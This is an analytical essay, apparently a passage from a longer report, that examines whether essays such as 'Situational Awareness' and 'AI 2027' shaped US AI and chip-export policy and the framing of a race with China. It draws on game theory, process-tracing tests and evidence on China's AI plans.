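"Superintelligence Strategy" needed less help to reach officials. Schmidt, a co-author, had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His co-authors were Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, and Dan Hendrycks, who ran the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

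*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no country would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Nuclear deterrence instead relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. MAIM works only if rivals can detect a project in time and seriously damage it. In "AI 2027", American cyberattacks barely slow China's leading company, so the threat of sabotage would be a weak deterrent.

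The proposal is also awkward for anyone who wants America to win the race to AGI, because an American Manhattan Project for AGI would invite sabotage. Yet Schmidt's own think tank had asked for several such programmes two months earlier.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the nonprofit's advocacy arm, urged policymakers to carry out the strategy. Hendrycks also explained it to a national security audience on a Lawfare podcast. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered the strategy's critics that September. No American official is known to have adopted MAIM or publicly responded to it. An official who favoured sabotaging foreign AI could also have got the idea from SCSP's memo.

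Canada's government came closest to taking up MAIM. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, co-hosted a workshop for about 30 people, including intelligence officials. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, came out in 2026. Among other things, it recommends considering rules for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", and cites MAIM in a footnote. But the report puts much more weight on international agreements, and its authors work outside government. The workshop's rules prevent anyone from reporting who said what, so the sabotage proposal may have come from an official, an academic or a company employee.

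The Canadian report also cites Amodei's "country of geniuses" and "AI 2027". "AI 2027" came out eight days after the workshop, so the reference to it must be a later addition. Someone who saw only the footnote might conclude that Canadian intelligence officials had discussed the scenario at the workshop.

### Podcasts and newsletters

Officials can follow podcasts and newsletters without anyone arranging a meeting. SCSP, for example, turned its memo into an episode called *AGI with PJ Maykish*. The best evidence that this route reaches Congress is that Neal Dunn asked Jack Clark about an experiment from Clark's newsletter.

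Newsletters also tell the AI community what officials said, sometimes describing it generously. TheZvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quoted a description of the June 2025 House hearing as the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Only five of the 14 members who spoke raised AGI, loss of control or automated research, though the description may still be true.

### Who pays for the access

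Critics object that a few donors are paying to give one outlook privileged access. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described Horizon's "small army of fellows". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, and many of its members fear an AI catastrophe. The newspaper objected that fellows had sometimes worked on policies the movement cared about, and noted that many effective altruists support chip export controls.

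Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was Horizon's first funder and also gave money towards RAND's AGI exercises. A Horizon fellow and a RAND game are therefore not entirely independent sources, though an official might not realise that they have a funder in common.

Horizon argues that lawmakers struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy, and need people who understand the next technologies. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* makes a similar case to donors. This is a good reason to have specialists in government, but it does not settle who should choose or pay them. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings, and the games support this, since players reached opposite conclusions about China. Donors can still affect which subjects get studied, and few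 other hypothetical technologies have had so many exercises.

AI companies have more money and better access to leaders than groups such as ControlAI, which had between 9 and 15 staff over 2025 and early 2026. In 2025 the industry pledged up to $200 million to new political committees that aim to influence elections. On a visit in June 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was due to meet White House officials, Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Claims Journal (2026). A fellow, however, can spend two years inside an office and help write its documents, which a visiting chief executive cannot do.

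Anthropic complicates the comparison because it is an AI company whose leaders share many of the donors' worries. Its briefings are both industry lobbying and a way for Amodei's ideas to reach officials.

### Which routes leave records

| Route | What the public can usually find | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paid lobbying | Quarterly spending, subjects, and which chamber or agency the lobbyists contacted | The officials' names and what they read |
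| Private briefings | A total, if the organiser publishes one | Who attended and what they heard |
| Tabletop exercises | A report on the game, sometimes with a count of players | Names, and who argued for what |
| Fellowships | The fellow's name and placement | The memos and questions the fellow drafted |
| Think-tank papers | The full text and footnotes | Which officials read it |
| Podcasts and newsletters | The recording or text | Who listened or read |

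Privately paid travel leaves one of the better records. In August 2025, Stanford University invited congressional staff to a three-day course on AI. The Clerk of the House's *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* lists 15 House participants, including one from the intelligence committee, and gives a detailed timetable, with sessions on chips, health care and schools and a three-hour National Security Council simulation. The House required the form because a private sponsor was paying for the trip. The same aides would not have had to file it to play RAND's game in Washington.

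## The claim that these texts turned AI into a race

Some critics believe the texts changed Washington for the worse. They say China wanted AI for its factories, hospitals and government offices and had no national drive for AGI. In their account, a few American writers, some of whom stood to profit, told officials that the first country to build AGI would permanently dominate the other. Officials who already distrusted Beijing believed the writers, cut China off from advanced chips and resisted safety rules at home. The critics argue that this gave Beijing a reason to start the race to build AGI that the officials feared. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), accused Amodei of having "stoked a narrative of an arms race abroad". By June 2026, the Bennett School of Public Policy had published an anthology of such criticism, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026).

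The critique combines three claims:

- The texts described a race that did not exist.
- Officials took the race framing from the texts.
- Officials who act on that framing make the race real.

Each needs its own evidence, and the critics themselves disagree about some of them.

### Securitisation and "Against Aschenbrenner"

Six weeks after "Situational Awareness", a writer who posts as Deogin published an early and detailed version of this claim, *Against Aschenbrenner*. It used securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. People securitise an issue when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience agrees, which makes measures they would normally reject seem necessary. Whether this happens does not depend on the number of deaths. Deogin imagined a coal plant near a border whose air pollution kills ten of the neighbouring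 country's citizens a year. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but a missile that killed five people might well start a war.

Deogin's main argument came from Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis examined how great powers had handled ten possible threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and AI. In Sears's account, governments that treat such a threat as a matter of national security try to protect the nation from a rival, usually with weapons and deterrence. Governments that treat it as a matter of humanity's security see the technology itself as the danger, and the natural response is for everyone to hold back. Sears found that the two approaches compete, and that when the national approach won, governments tended to fail to address the common danger. The great powers never agreed to put atomic energy under international control, for example,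 but they did better on the ozone hole and biological weapons.

Deogin counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". Three of its seven uses of "existential" referred to a race with China, and only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity. Deogin argued that officials who think national survival depends on AGI will race even if nobody is racing against them. Something similar happened in the Cold War, when American officials believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist. Deogin also doubted that a government that believed this would use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, because the fear that produced the lead would remain.

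Stephen Clare replied in the comments that the post treated the matter as a choice between narratives and ignored incentives. Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and rejected it as too tempting to break. The post's author admitted missing that passage but still thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed treaties too quickly, and Clare agreed. Clare also pointed out that Aschenbrenner saw American leadership as a way to protect humanity's future. If so, we can tell from the word counts which danger he thought more pressing, but not whom he wanted to protect.

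The post warned of effects the essay might have, but July 2024 was too early to show whether they had happened. One commenter wrote that reading "Situational Awareness" had moved them "pretty hardcore" towards a national security approach, and that Deogin's reply had left them "a little chastened". So the essay could change a reader's mind, though as far as anyone knows this reader was not an official. Deogin also conceded that governments had long treated AI as a technology for national supremacy, which made Aschenbrenner's framing easier to promote than the alternative. That is a reason to think many officials already agreed with much of that framing.

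### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, attacked Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies the month it came out. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued that if the West followed the plan, China would almost certainly race too, and both would cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides would lose if either finished. He expected AGI to arrive before anyone knew how to control it.

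Under his alternative, each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for medicines and aircraft, out of self-interest, and would hold back AGI until its developers could show they could control it. This would not require a treaty at the start. The United States and China could harmonise their standards later and press other countries to adopt them.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the two sides mainly disagree about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears dictatorship more may accept a risky race to prevent it. By September 2026 Amodei had moved closer to Tegmark's view on how fast companies should develop AI, but he still wanted America to keep its lead.

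Tegmark's argument holds even if China was already racing. But he offered no evidence from China for his prediction that it would follow the West, and other critics have since looked at China much more closely.

### Whether China was racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, has argued most persistently that the US and China were not in a race to superintelligence. His paper "The most dangerous fiction" concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt it is imminent. They think the race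 to AGI is among American companies.

China's published plans mostly support them. Yi-Ling Liu, who has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported in Transformer that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to get industries to use AI. The March 2026 five-year plan's only reference to AGI is a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu also found no concerted government effort to centralise computing power, which a national AGI project would need. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a Chinese official who uses it may not mean what Amodei or Aschenbrenner does.

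Kyle Chan, who studies China at Brookings, made a similar case to Ross Douthat in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* in May 2026. He said China was running several races at once. It wanted better models, cheaper models, more users and more robots, partly because its workforce is shrinking. He doubted that it had a secret AGI Manhattan Project, since the construction and electricity use would be too large to hide. His best evidence was Beijing's response after Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. Chinese AI companies badly wanted the chips, but Beijing preferred to support its own chipmakers. Chan thought a government sprinting for AGI would have bought as many as possible before Washington changed its mind.

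That is good evidence against a sprint in 2026 but weaker evidence against a long contest, because a government expecting to compete with America for decades might also give up some computing power now to build its own chip industry.

China is competing in AI. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, say they want to build AGI. Chan put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the American ones, and Kimi K3 came close to the frontier two months later. Xi Jinping urged the Politburo in April 2025 to seek a competitive edge in AI, according to Transcend Media Service's *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US and China*. The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts that AI will give either country a decisive advantage but sees Chinese labs in dogged pursuit. An official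 could therefore say correctly that America was racing China to build better AI, but had much less evidence for saying that China's government was racing to AGI. Funding is one sign of the difference, since Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in funding rounds and a share offering, according to Liu, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Douthat raised a harder objection, that American policy might have kept China from racing. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, gave Liu some support for this when she said that betting everything on computing power would not make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. Chan guessed that with better chips Beijing would just do more of what it was already doing. If he is wrong, the chip controls partly explain why the critics found no race.

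The texts mostly put China's sprint in the future. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so. "AI 2027" had China's leader start to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. That prediction was at best early, since Rendall and colleagues still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The claim that China was already racing to AGI came from people such as Jacob Helberg of the US-China commission and Representative Krishnamoorthi, who went further than Aschenbrenner on this point.

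### Where officials got the race framing

American officials and executives were talking about beating China in AI long before June 2024. The table gives examples from before and after that date.

| When | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Restricting innovation would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" |
| 2019 | Defense Secretary Mark Esper | Technology companies should work with the military on AI, given China's ambitions |
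| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | The United States "must win the AI competition" |
| November 2024 | US-China commission | Congress should fund a programme "racing to and acquiring" AGI |
| May 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz | To beat China, America should "outrace them in innovation" |
| July 2025 | White House AI Action Plan | America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI |
| September 2026 | President Trump | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" |

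In June 2024, the same month "Situational Awareness" came out, McInerney (2024) wrote in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that talk of an "AI arms race" had become increasingly prominent over the previous five years. He and Heeks (2025) reviewed academic and policy writing in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* and concluded that the framing came largely from state actors and policy pundits, who saw AI's military uses as key to national security. A literature review cannot isolate the effect of one essay, but these findings make it very unlikely that the essays started the talk of a race.

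A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. If these texts influenced officials, they probably did so by turning a familiar rivalry into a race for a permanent advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a May 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the older talk of competition from a race for total world domination. The texts describe something close to the second, in which the first country to build AGI gains a lead its rival can never overcome.

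There is some evidence that officials came to treat AI as a race, but the essays were not the only possible cause. Liu reported in Transformer that important members of the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Three ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. Liu named Amodei as a source of this thinking, but also think tanks and foundations, including RAND. Amodei had credited the name of his "entente strategy" to a RAND draft, so in that case an idea had gone from a think tank into an essay. The administration had only seven months left when Aschenbrenner published.

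Sam Altman was making the argument in private seven years before his op-ed. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that he was using the warning as "a sales pitch". The critics may therefore have a better case against what company leaders told officials in meetings than against what those leaders published.

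Trump administration officials described AI as a race but rejected the reason Amodei and Aschenbrenner had given for it, which was that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which makes it a race for customers. If officials had learned about the race from Amodei or Aschenbrenner, they would probably have kept that reason. This suggests that Krishnan and Sacks got the race framing from somewhere else.

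Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used language closer to that of the texts. Lawfare quoted him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Most AI safety researchers would reject that conclusion, but "alignment" is a term from their field, so some of the field's language had reached the Pentagon. Hegseth could have picked up the word from almost any AI company.

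People other than essayists also told officials that AI was a race. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War." A busy official is much more likely to have seen the advertisement than to have read a long essay.

Officials' existing concerns about China may also have shaped the texts. Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A writer who wanted officials to take AGI seriously therefore had good reason to bring up China, whatever the writer thought about a race. If a writer did so for that reason, an official's agreement with the text would show that the writer had understood the audience.

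Some of the texts warn against racing. In the race ending of "AI 2027", almost everyone dies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists Altman, Amodei and the US-China commission among the supporters of a race, but notes that the "AI 2027" team predicted one without endorsing it. Critics answer that a vivid warning can still spread the idea of a race, and people disagree about whether this happened with Vance. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus complains more broadly that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. His complaint doesn't depend on China, because a warning that AGI is close can also attract investors.

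### How a false belief can start a race

The critics' most important point is that officials can adopt a false belief and make it true by acting on it. A simple game shows how. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain themselves or to race, which here means putting speed ahead of safety. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for the United States, and the second is how good it is for China. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

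| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| The United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each government gets its best result, worth 4, if both hold back, and its worst, worth 0, if it holds back alone. Racing is worth 3 if the other government holds back and 1 if both race. If American officials think there is a 30% chance that China is racing, holding back is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to them on average and racing is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, so they should hold back.

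Now suppose that an essay persuades them that the chance is 70%, although China is holding back. Restraint is now worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and racing is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, so they race. China's leaders see this and race too, because restraint would now get them 0 and racing gets them 1. Each side ends up with 1 when it could have had 4. When the American officials later check, they will see China racing and conclude that they were right.

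With these numbers, the tipping point is 50%. An essay that moved officials from 45% to 55% would start the race, but a larger shift, from 10% to 40%, would change their minds about China without changing what they did.

The result depends on both governments preferring joint restraint to winning alone. Aschenbrenner would probably dispute that. If winning alone were worth 5, racing would be better for the United States whatever China did, since it would get 5 instead of 4 if China held back and 1 instead of 0 if China raced. A false belief about China would then make no difference to the US decision, which was Clare's point about incentives. On Tegmark's view, every outcome except joint restraint should be worth close to zero to both sides, because everyone loses if either finishes. A government that agreed with him would gain nothing by racing, even if it were sure that China was.

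A false belief is therefore most dangerous when officials would like both sides to hold back but fear that only their own side will. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who want to race overestimate the value of winning. If superintelligence gave a decisive military advantage and governments cared most about survival, the race would make war between the great powers more likely. It would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI and weaken liberal democracy at home. Officials who accepted this argument would lower the 3 in the table and need to be surer that China was racing before they joined in.

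### Whether China has responded

In the game, China races because it sees America racing. The texts could have caused this in reality only if they changed American policy and Beijing changed its plans in response. The clearest evidence would be Chinese officials or scholars citing "Situational Awareness" or one of Amodei's essays as a reason to speed up.

The most direct Chinese reaction in Liu's article is to the White House's AI Action Plan, not to the essays. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released the plan. One Chinese participant said that its first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is useful evidence that American race language can do harm in China even if it does not start a race, but it is one person's remark, reported second-hand. The plan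 never uses the term AGI, so the essays are an unlikely source of its first line.

China has responded more clearly to the chip controls. Chan agreed with critics that the controls had pushed Beijing to concentrate on making its own chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which Washington takes more aggressive measures and a cornered China looks for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly over Taiwan. Amodei has repeatedly asked for tighter controls in his essays, so he shares some responsibility if they make this escalation worse. But the first controls date from 2022, before any of the texts, and Chan still wanted to keep the current ones because he worried about Chinese cyberattacks.

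China also had reasons to worry about falling behind that did not depend on American essays, because its leaders could see what American companies had built. Chan traced this worry to AlphaGo, whose victory over the world's best human player alarmed Chinese officials and AI companies, and said ChatGPT had revived it.

If the texts had set off a Chinese race, there should be more sign of it by now. By October 2026, Washington had restricted China's access to chips for four years and talked about an AI race for even longer, yet Rendall and colleagues still did not think China was racing to superintelligence. They believe China may feel forced to race if the race narrative takes hold. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, which could be an early sign of a race. For now, evidence that China is not racing weakens the claim that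 American writers have made it race.

One reason may be that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in this kind of race either. Rendall and colleagues point to the repeated loosening of chip controls, including the H200 sales. In the game, China's leaders respond to American actions, and in 2026 they saw the US government talk about winning while offering to sell them the chips.

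## Testing whether the texts changed policy

Researchers can use process tracing to test whether a text changed an official's position. They look for the evidence they would expect to find if it did, and for the evidence they would expect under each rival explanation. Suppose a former official says that "Situational Awareness" persuaded her to support tighter chip export controls. Nobody can observe what she would have done without the essay, but if she is right, she should have read it before she made up her mind, and her earlier memos should be less enthusiastic about the controls than her later ones.

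A claim that a text changed policy has to be precise enough that evidence could disprove it. "The essay influenced chip policy" is too vague, because it is consistent with almost any record. A more precise claim is that the essay led an official to back a ban that she would otherwise have opposed, which would be false if she had asked for the ban before the essay came out.

### Four tests

In the 1990s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four tests that differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it.

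| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It becomes slightly more likely | It becomes slightly less likely | The US-China commission invoked the Manhattan Project five months after Aschenbrenner did |
| Hoop | It survives, but so may its rivals | It is false | The text came out before the official made the decision |
| Smoking gun | It is almost certainly true | Little changes | A commissioner's email tells the staff to add a recommendation because of the essay |
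| Doubly decisive | It is true and its rivals are false | It is false | A complete set of dated drafts and notes shows who added the recommendation, when and why |

Hoop tests have settled more of these questions than any other kind, because dates are usually public. The simplest requires the text to come before the decision, and the October 2022 chip controls fail it. Other decisions pass that test but fail a stricter one, which requires the text to come before officials took up the problem. In his last week or so in office, President Biden signed an order to speed up permits for data centres and their power supply, seven months after Aschenbrenner had called for a huge expansion of both. But Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that the White House began paying close attention to the power shortage in late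 2023. Aschenbrenner's essay may have added urgency, but it cannot have first alerted the White House to the problem.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the claim it is used to test. Vance's remark that he had read "the paper" is close to conclusive evidence that he read "AI 2027", but only weak evidence that it changed one of his decisions.

Nobody has published conclusive evidence that any text since June 2024 reached level five, a changed decision. This is only weak evidence that the texts changed no decisions, because the emails and drafts most likely to contain proof have not been released.

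### What the White House believed before June 2024

According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech on 16 September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as chips was no longer enough, and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". If he had given the same speech two years later, many people would have credited Aschenbrenner. The chip controls followed three weeks after the speech, although CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* notes that part of the policy had come out on 1 September.

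The White House had also considered a race to AGI. Sullivan told TIME that in 2022 he started an interagency exercise to plan for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials met in the Situation Room, including representatives from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments, the White House science office and the office of the director of national intelligence. They played out how the United States and China might respond to each other's moves in a race.

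The details are classified, and Sullivan is the only source TIME names for the exercise. He was also speaking in 2025, when it looked wise to have planned early for AGI. If his date is right, though, officials were simulating a race to AGI at least 17 months before Aschenbrenner published.

Three people who worked on the chip controls have explained what convinced them. Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the strongest technical evidence was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. Scaling laws describe how AI models improve predictably as developers use more compute to train them. GPT-3 came out that May and gave Buchanan more evidence that large investments would pay off. That summer he argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington should focus on computing power instead of data. The article is better evidence of what convinced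 him than his later interviews, because he wrote it before he had a policy to defend.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, described a less certain group in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He said some colleagues were sure that the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it a strong possibility, but all of them thought the controls were worth having either way. They also had a legal method ready from 2020, when the first Trump administration cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips made with American technology, even in foreign factories. Biden's officials extended the method to all of China for certain kinds of chips.

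Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the council and now works for Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that language models were a big focus of the 2022 controls. But he said it was easier to explain to people that computers with these chips could model nuclear weapons. He said the nuclear explanation was true, but not on a scale that the controls would really affect. Buchanan defends the official reasons more firmly and says the controls made sense without any assumption about AGI.

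Officials may publish the reason easiest to defend, so a researcher who relied on the public case for the controls could underestimate how much language models mattered. The same could be true of later decisions, since an official who restricted chips because she expected AGI in 2027 might well cite missiles as the reason in her memo.

The three accounts are also less independent than they look. Buchanan lists himself, McGuire and Chhabra as members of one small group that came to the White House with the same convictions about computing power. All three still support the controls.

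### Whether the labs and earlier authors got there first

AI companies and earlier authors had already reached many of the officials most likely to act on the essays. Buchanan's group included Teddy Collins, who discussed his work at the AI lab DeepMind and the White House in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, the key work on the controls came from people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown research centre, and the White House science office.

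Buchanan had also popularised the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Compute 101*. He became an official himself, so his writing did not have to persuade one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* names "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through computing power, as one of two main sources of the export controls.

Officials also heard from the labs directly. Buchanan told Klein that the labs never lobbied him for individual policies, though they did say they would need a lot of energy. Mostly they told him that powerful AI was coming "much sooner than you think" and that the government should get ready. An official who had heard this from the heads of the labs would have found little new in the main message of the 2024 essays.

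In an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host asked Sullivan what most informed his thinking and mentioned "manifesto type documents" as one possibility. Sullivan answered by describing the people he had met, who included the leaders of all the frontier labs, sceptics, investors and academics. He also said that demonstrations early in his time in office had made an impression on him, because seeing a model work has a different effect from hearing about it.

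The scaling research persuaded officials to restrict chips in 2022, and Aschenbrenner and Amodei based their forecasts on the same trend two years later. Similar arguments in an essay and a policy may therefore reflect this common source rather than the essay's influence on the policy. In one case the policy probably influenced the essay, since "Situational Awareness" praises the 2022 controls.

The scaling paper may be the best example of a text by one of these authors influencing policy. It was a technical paper that contained no requests to governments.

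### Rival causes after June 2024

Policy may instead simply have stayed on its existing path. Phenomenal World (2025) describes Biden as deepening an antagonism towards China that his predecessor had pioneered. If this explains the later chip decisions, they should look like extensions of earlier rules, and many do. Controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, came about two years after the first round of controls, and so after "Situational Awareness". But Buchanan says the team should have introduced them earlier. If an essay had caused them, there should be some sign that officials changed their minds about memory chips after June 2024.

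New models are another possible cause. They can worry officials who have read nothing about AI, and those officials will tend to talk about what a particular model did. An official influenced by "AI 2027" would be more likely to worry about something no public model had yet done.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But the White House could hardly have prepared the repeal in response to a model released that day, so R1 fails the hoop test as the cause, and Sacks was using it to justify a decision already made.

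DeepSeek probably did affect what came next, though people responded to it in opposite ways. OpenAI's chief lobbyist told the White House that it showed America's lead was narrowing, and asked for less regulation. TIME reported that it strengthened the administration's belief in letting American companies move faster. Buchanan, whose White House colleagues had been watching DeepSeek since November 2023, thought America should tighten the chip controls. People mostly drew the conclusion they already favoured, and readers of an essay could do the same.

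Lobbying should leave a different pattern, in which a decision follows a meeting and matches what the company asked for. The return of H20 sales in July 2025 fits this pattern well. Amodei's lobbying is harder to separate from his essays because he asks for the same things in both. A decision would be evidence that an essay had influence only if an official acted on a passage that Anthropic's staff had not already raised with her, or if she had never dealt with the company.

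Security incidents can change policy within days. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the model was offline by the Friday after its Tuesday launch. Schneider (2026) wrote in *Emergency Pod* that the apparent triggers were a worry that users could get round the model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Those triggers would be enough to explain the decision without any influence from an essay.

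The essays' argument about automated research was evidently not the main reason for the July 2025 AI Action Plan. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, told TIME that most people there thought an intelligence explosion was "overblown and unlikely to happen". A few of the plan's drafters may have disagreed.

### How little shared wording proves

Shared vocabulary is the evidence people cite most often that a text changed policy, but it is weak evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a commission recommends a government AGI programme and compares it to the Manhattan Project, a few months after an essay did the same. Before considering the wording, a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the essay shaped the recommendation, meaning that without it the commission would have recommended something clearly different.

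She estimates a 60% chance that a commission influenced by the essay would make the comparison, and a 30% chance that a commission that had never heard of the essay would still make it, because the comparison is so common.

In 100 such commissions, the essay would have shaped 20 of the recommendations, and 12 of those would make the comparison. So would 24 of the other 80. The essay would therefore have shaped 12 of the 36 recommendations that make the comparison, or one in three. Finding the comparison raises the probability that the essay shaped the recommendation from 20% to 33%, so the researcher should still think that it probably did not.

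The size of the change depends on the ratio of 60% to 30%, which is 2 to 1. A more unusual match would give her much stronger evidence. Suppose the recommendation repeats an odd factual mistake from the essay. An influenced commission might repeat the mistake only 10% of the time, but an uninfluenced one would make it perhaps once in a thousand times, a ratio of 100 to 1.

| Probability before considering the wording | After a common comparison (2 to 1) | After a copied mistake (100 to 1) |
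|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 84% |
| 20% | 33% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% | 99% |

A commission's omissions are also evidence. If the essay's most urgent request was for better lab security, an influenced commission might leave that out 30% of the time and an uninfluenced one 60%. A recommendation that makes the comparison but ignores lab security would then return the researcher's estimate to her original 20%.

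Several shared phrases are weaker evidence of influence than they may seem, because people who talk about AGI and a race with China tend to use the phrases together, wherever they picked them up.

Sullivan's interviews show that shared vocabulary can be misleading evidence of influence. In January 2025, Axios summarised his warning that the next few years would decide whether China or America won the "AI arms race". The article appeared 12 days after Amodei and Pottinger's op-ed, but Sullivan had been planning for such a race since 2022. In August 2025 he spoke of "a nation of geniuses in a data center", which is nearly Amodei's phrase, but he mentioned it as an example of an idea he found hard to grasp.

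In March 2025, Buchanan worried that people at San Francisco house parties were discussing the techniques behind AI models, even if they weren't sharing the models themselves. Aschenbrenner had already made the same distinction between stealing a model and learning the methods. This similarity is better evidence of influence than a reference to the Manhattan Project, but Buchanan could also have learned the distinction from people who had been to the parties.

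### The cases compared

The table gives the highest level that the public evidence supports for each case, and what could raise it.

| Text and officials | Highest level | Basis | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" and officials in office | 1, circulates | Press reports that name no official | An official who says when they read it |
| "Situational Awareness" and the US-China commission | 1 | It was circulating in Washington; no commissioner is known to have read it | Drafts of the recommendation |
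| Amodei's chip essays and the decisions on chip sales | 1 | Senators met him but did not cite the essays | Commerce Department memos from early 2025 |
| The texts and members of Congress at the 2025 hearings | 1 | Witnesses passed on Amodei's phrase and date; no member named a text | Aides' briefing papers |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the September 2026 accord | 1 | Timing, and a resemblance between the audits and Amodei's evaluators | Dated invitations and drafts |
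| "AI 2027" and Vance | 2, reads | His own remark | A memo or speech that uses its argument |
| "AI 2027" and Sullivan | 2, after he left office | He said he read it and shared it "extremely broadly" | Nothing, for his decisions in office, which came before it |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" and Buchanan | 3, cites, after he left office | He named it to Klein and said there was a lot in it to agree with | Proof that he read it before January 2025 and acted on it |
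| Amodei's forecasts and the European Commission | 3 | The Commission named him as a source, but no essay is known | Emails from before von der Leyen's speech |
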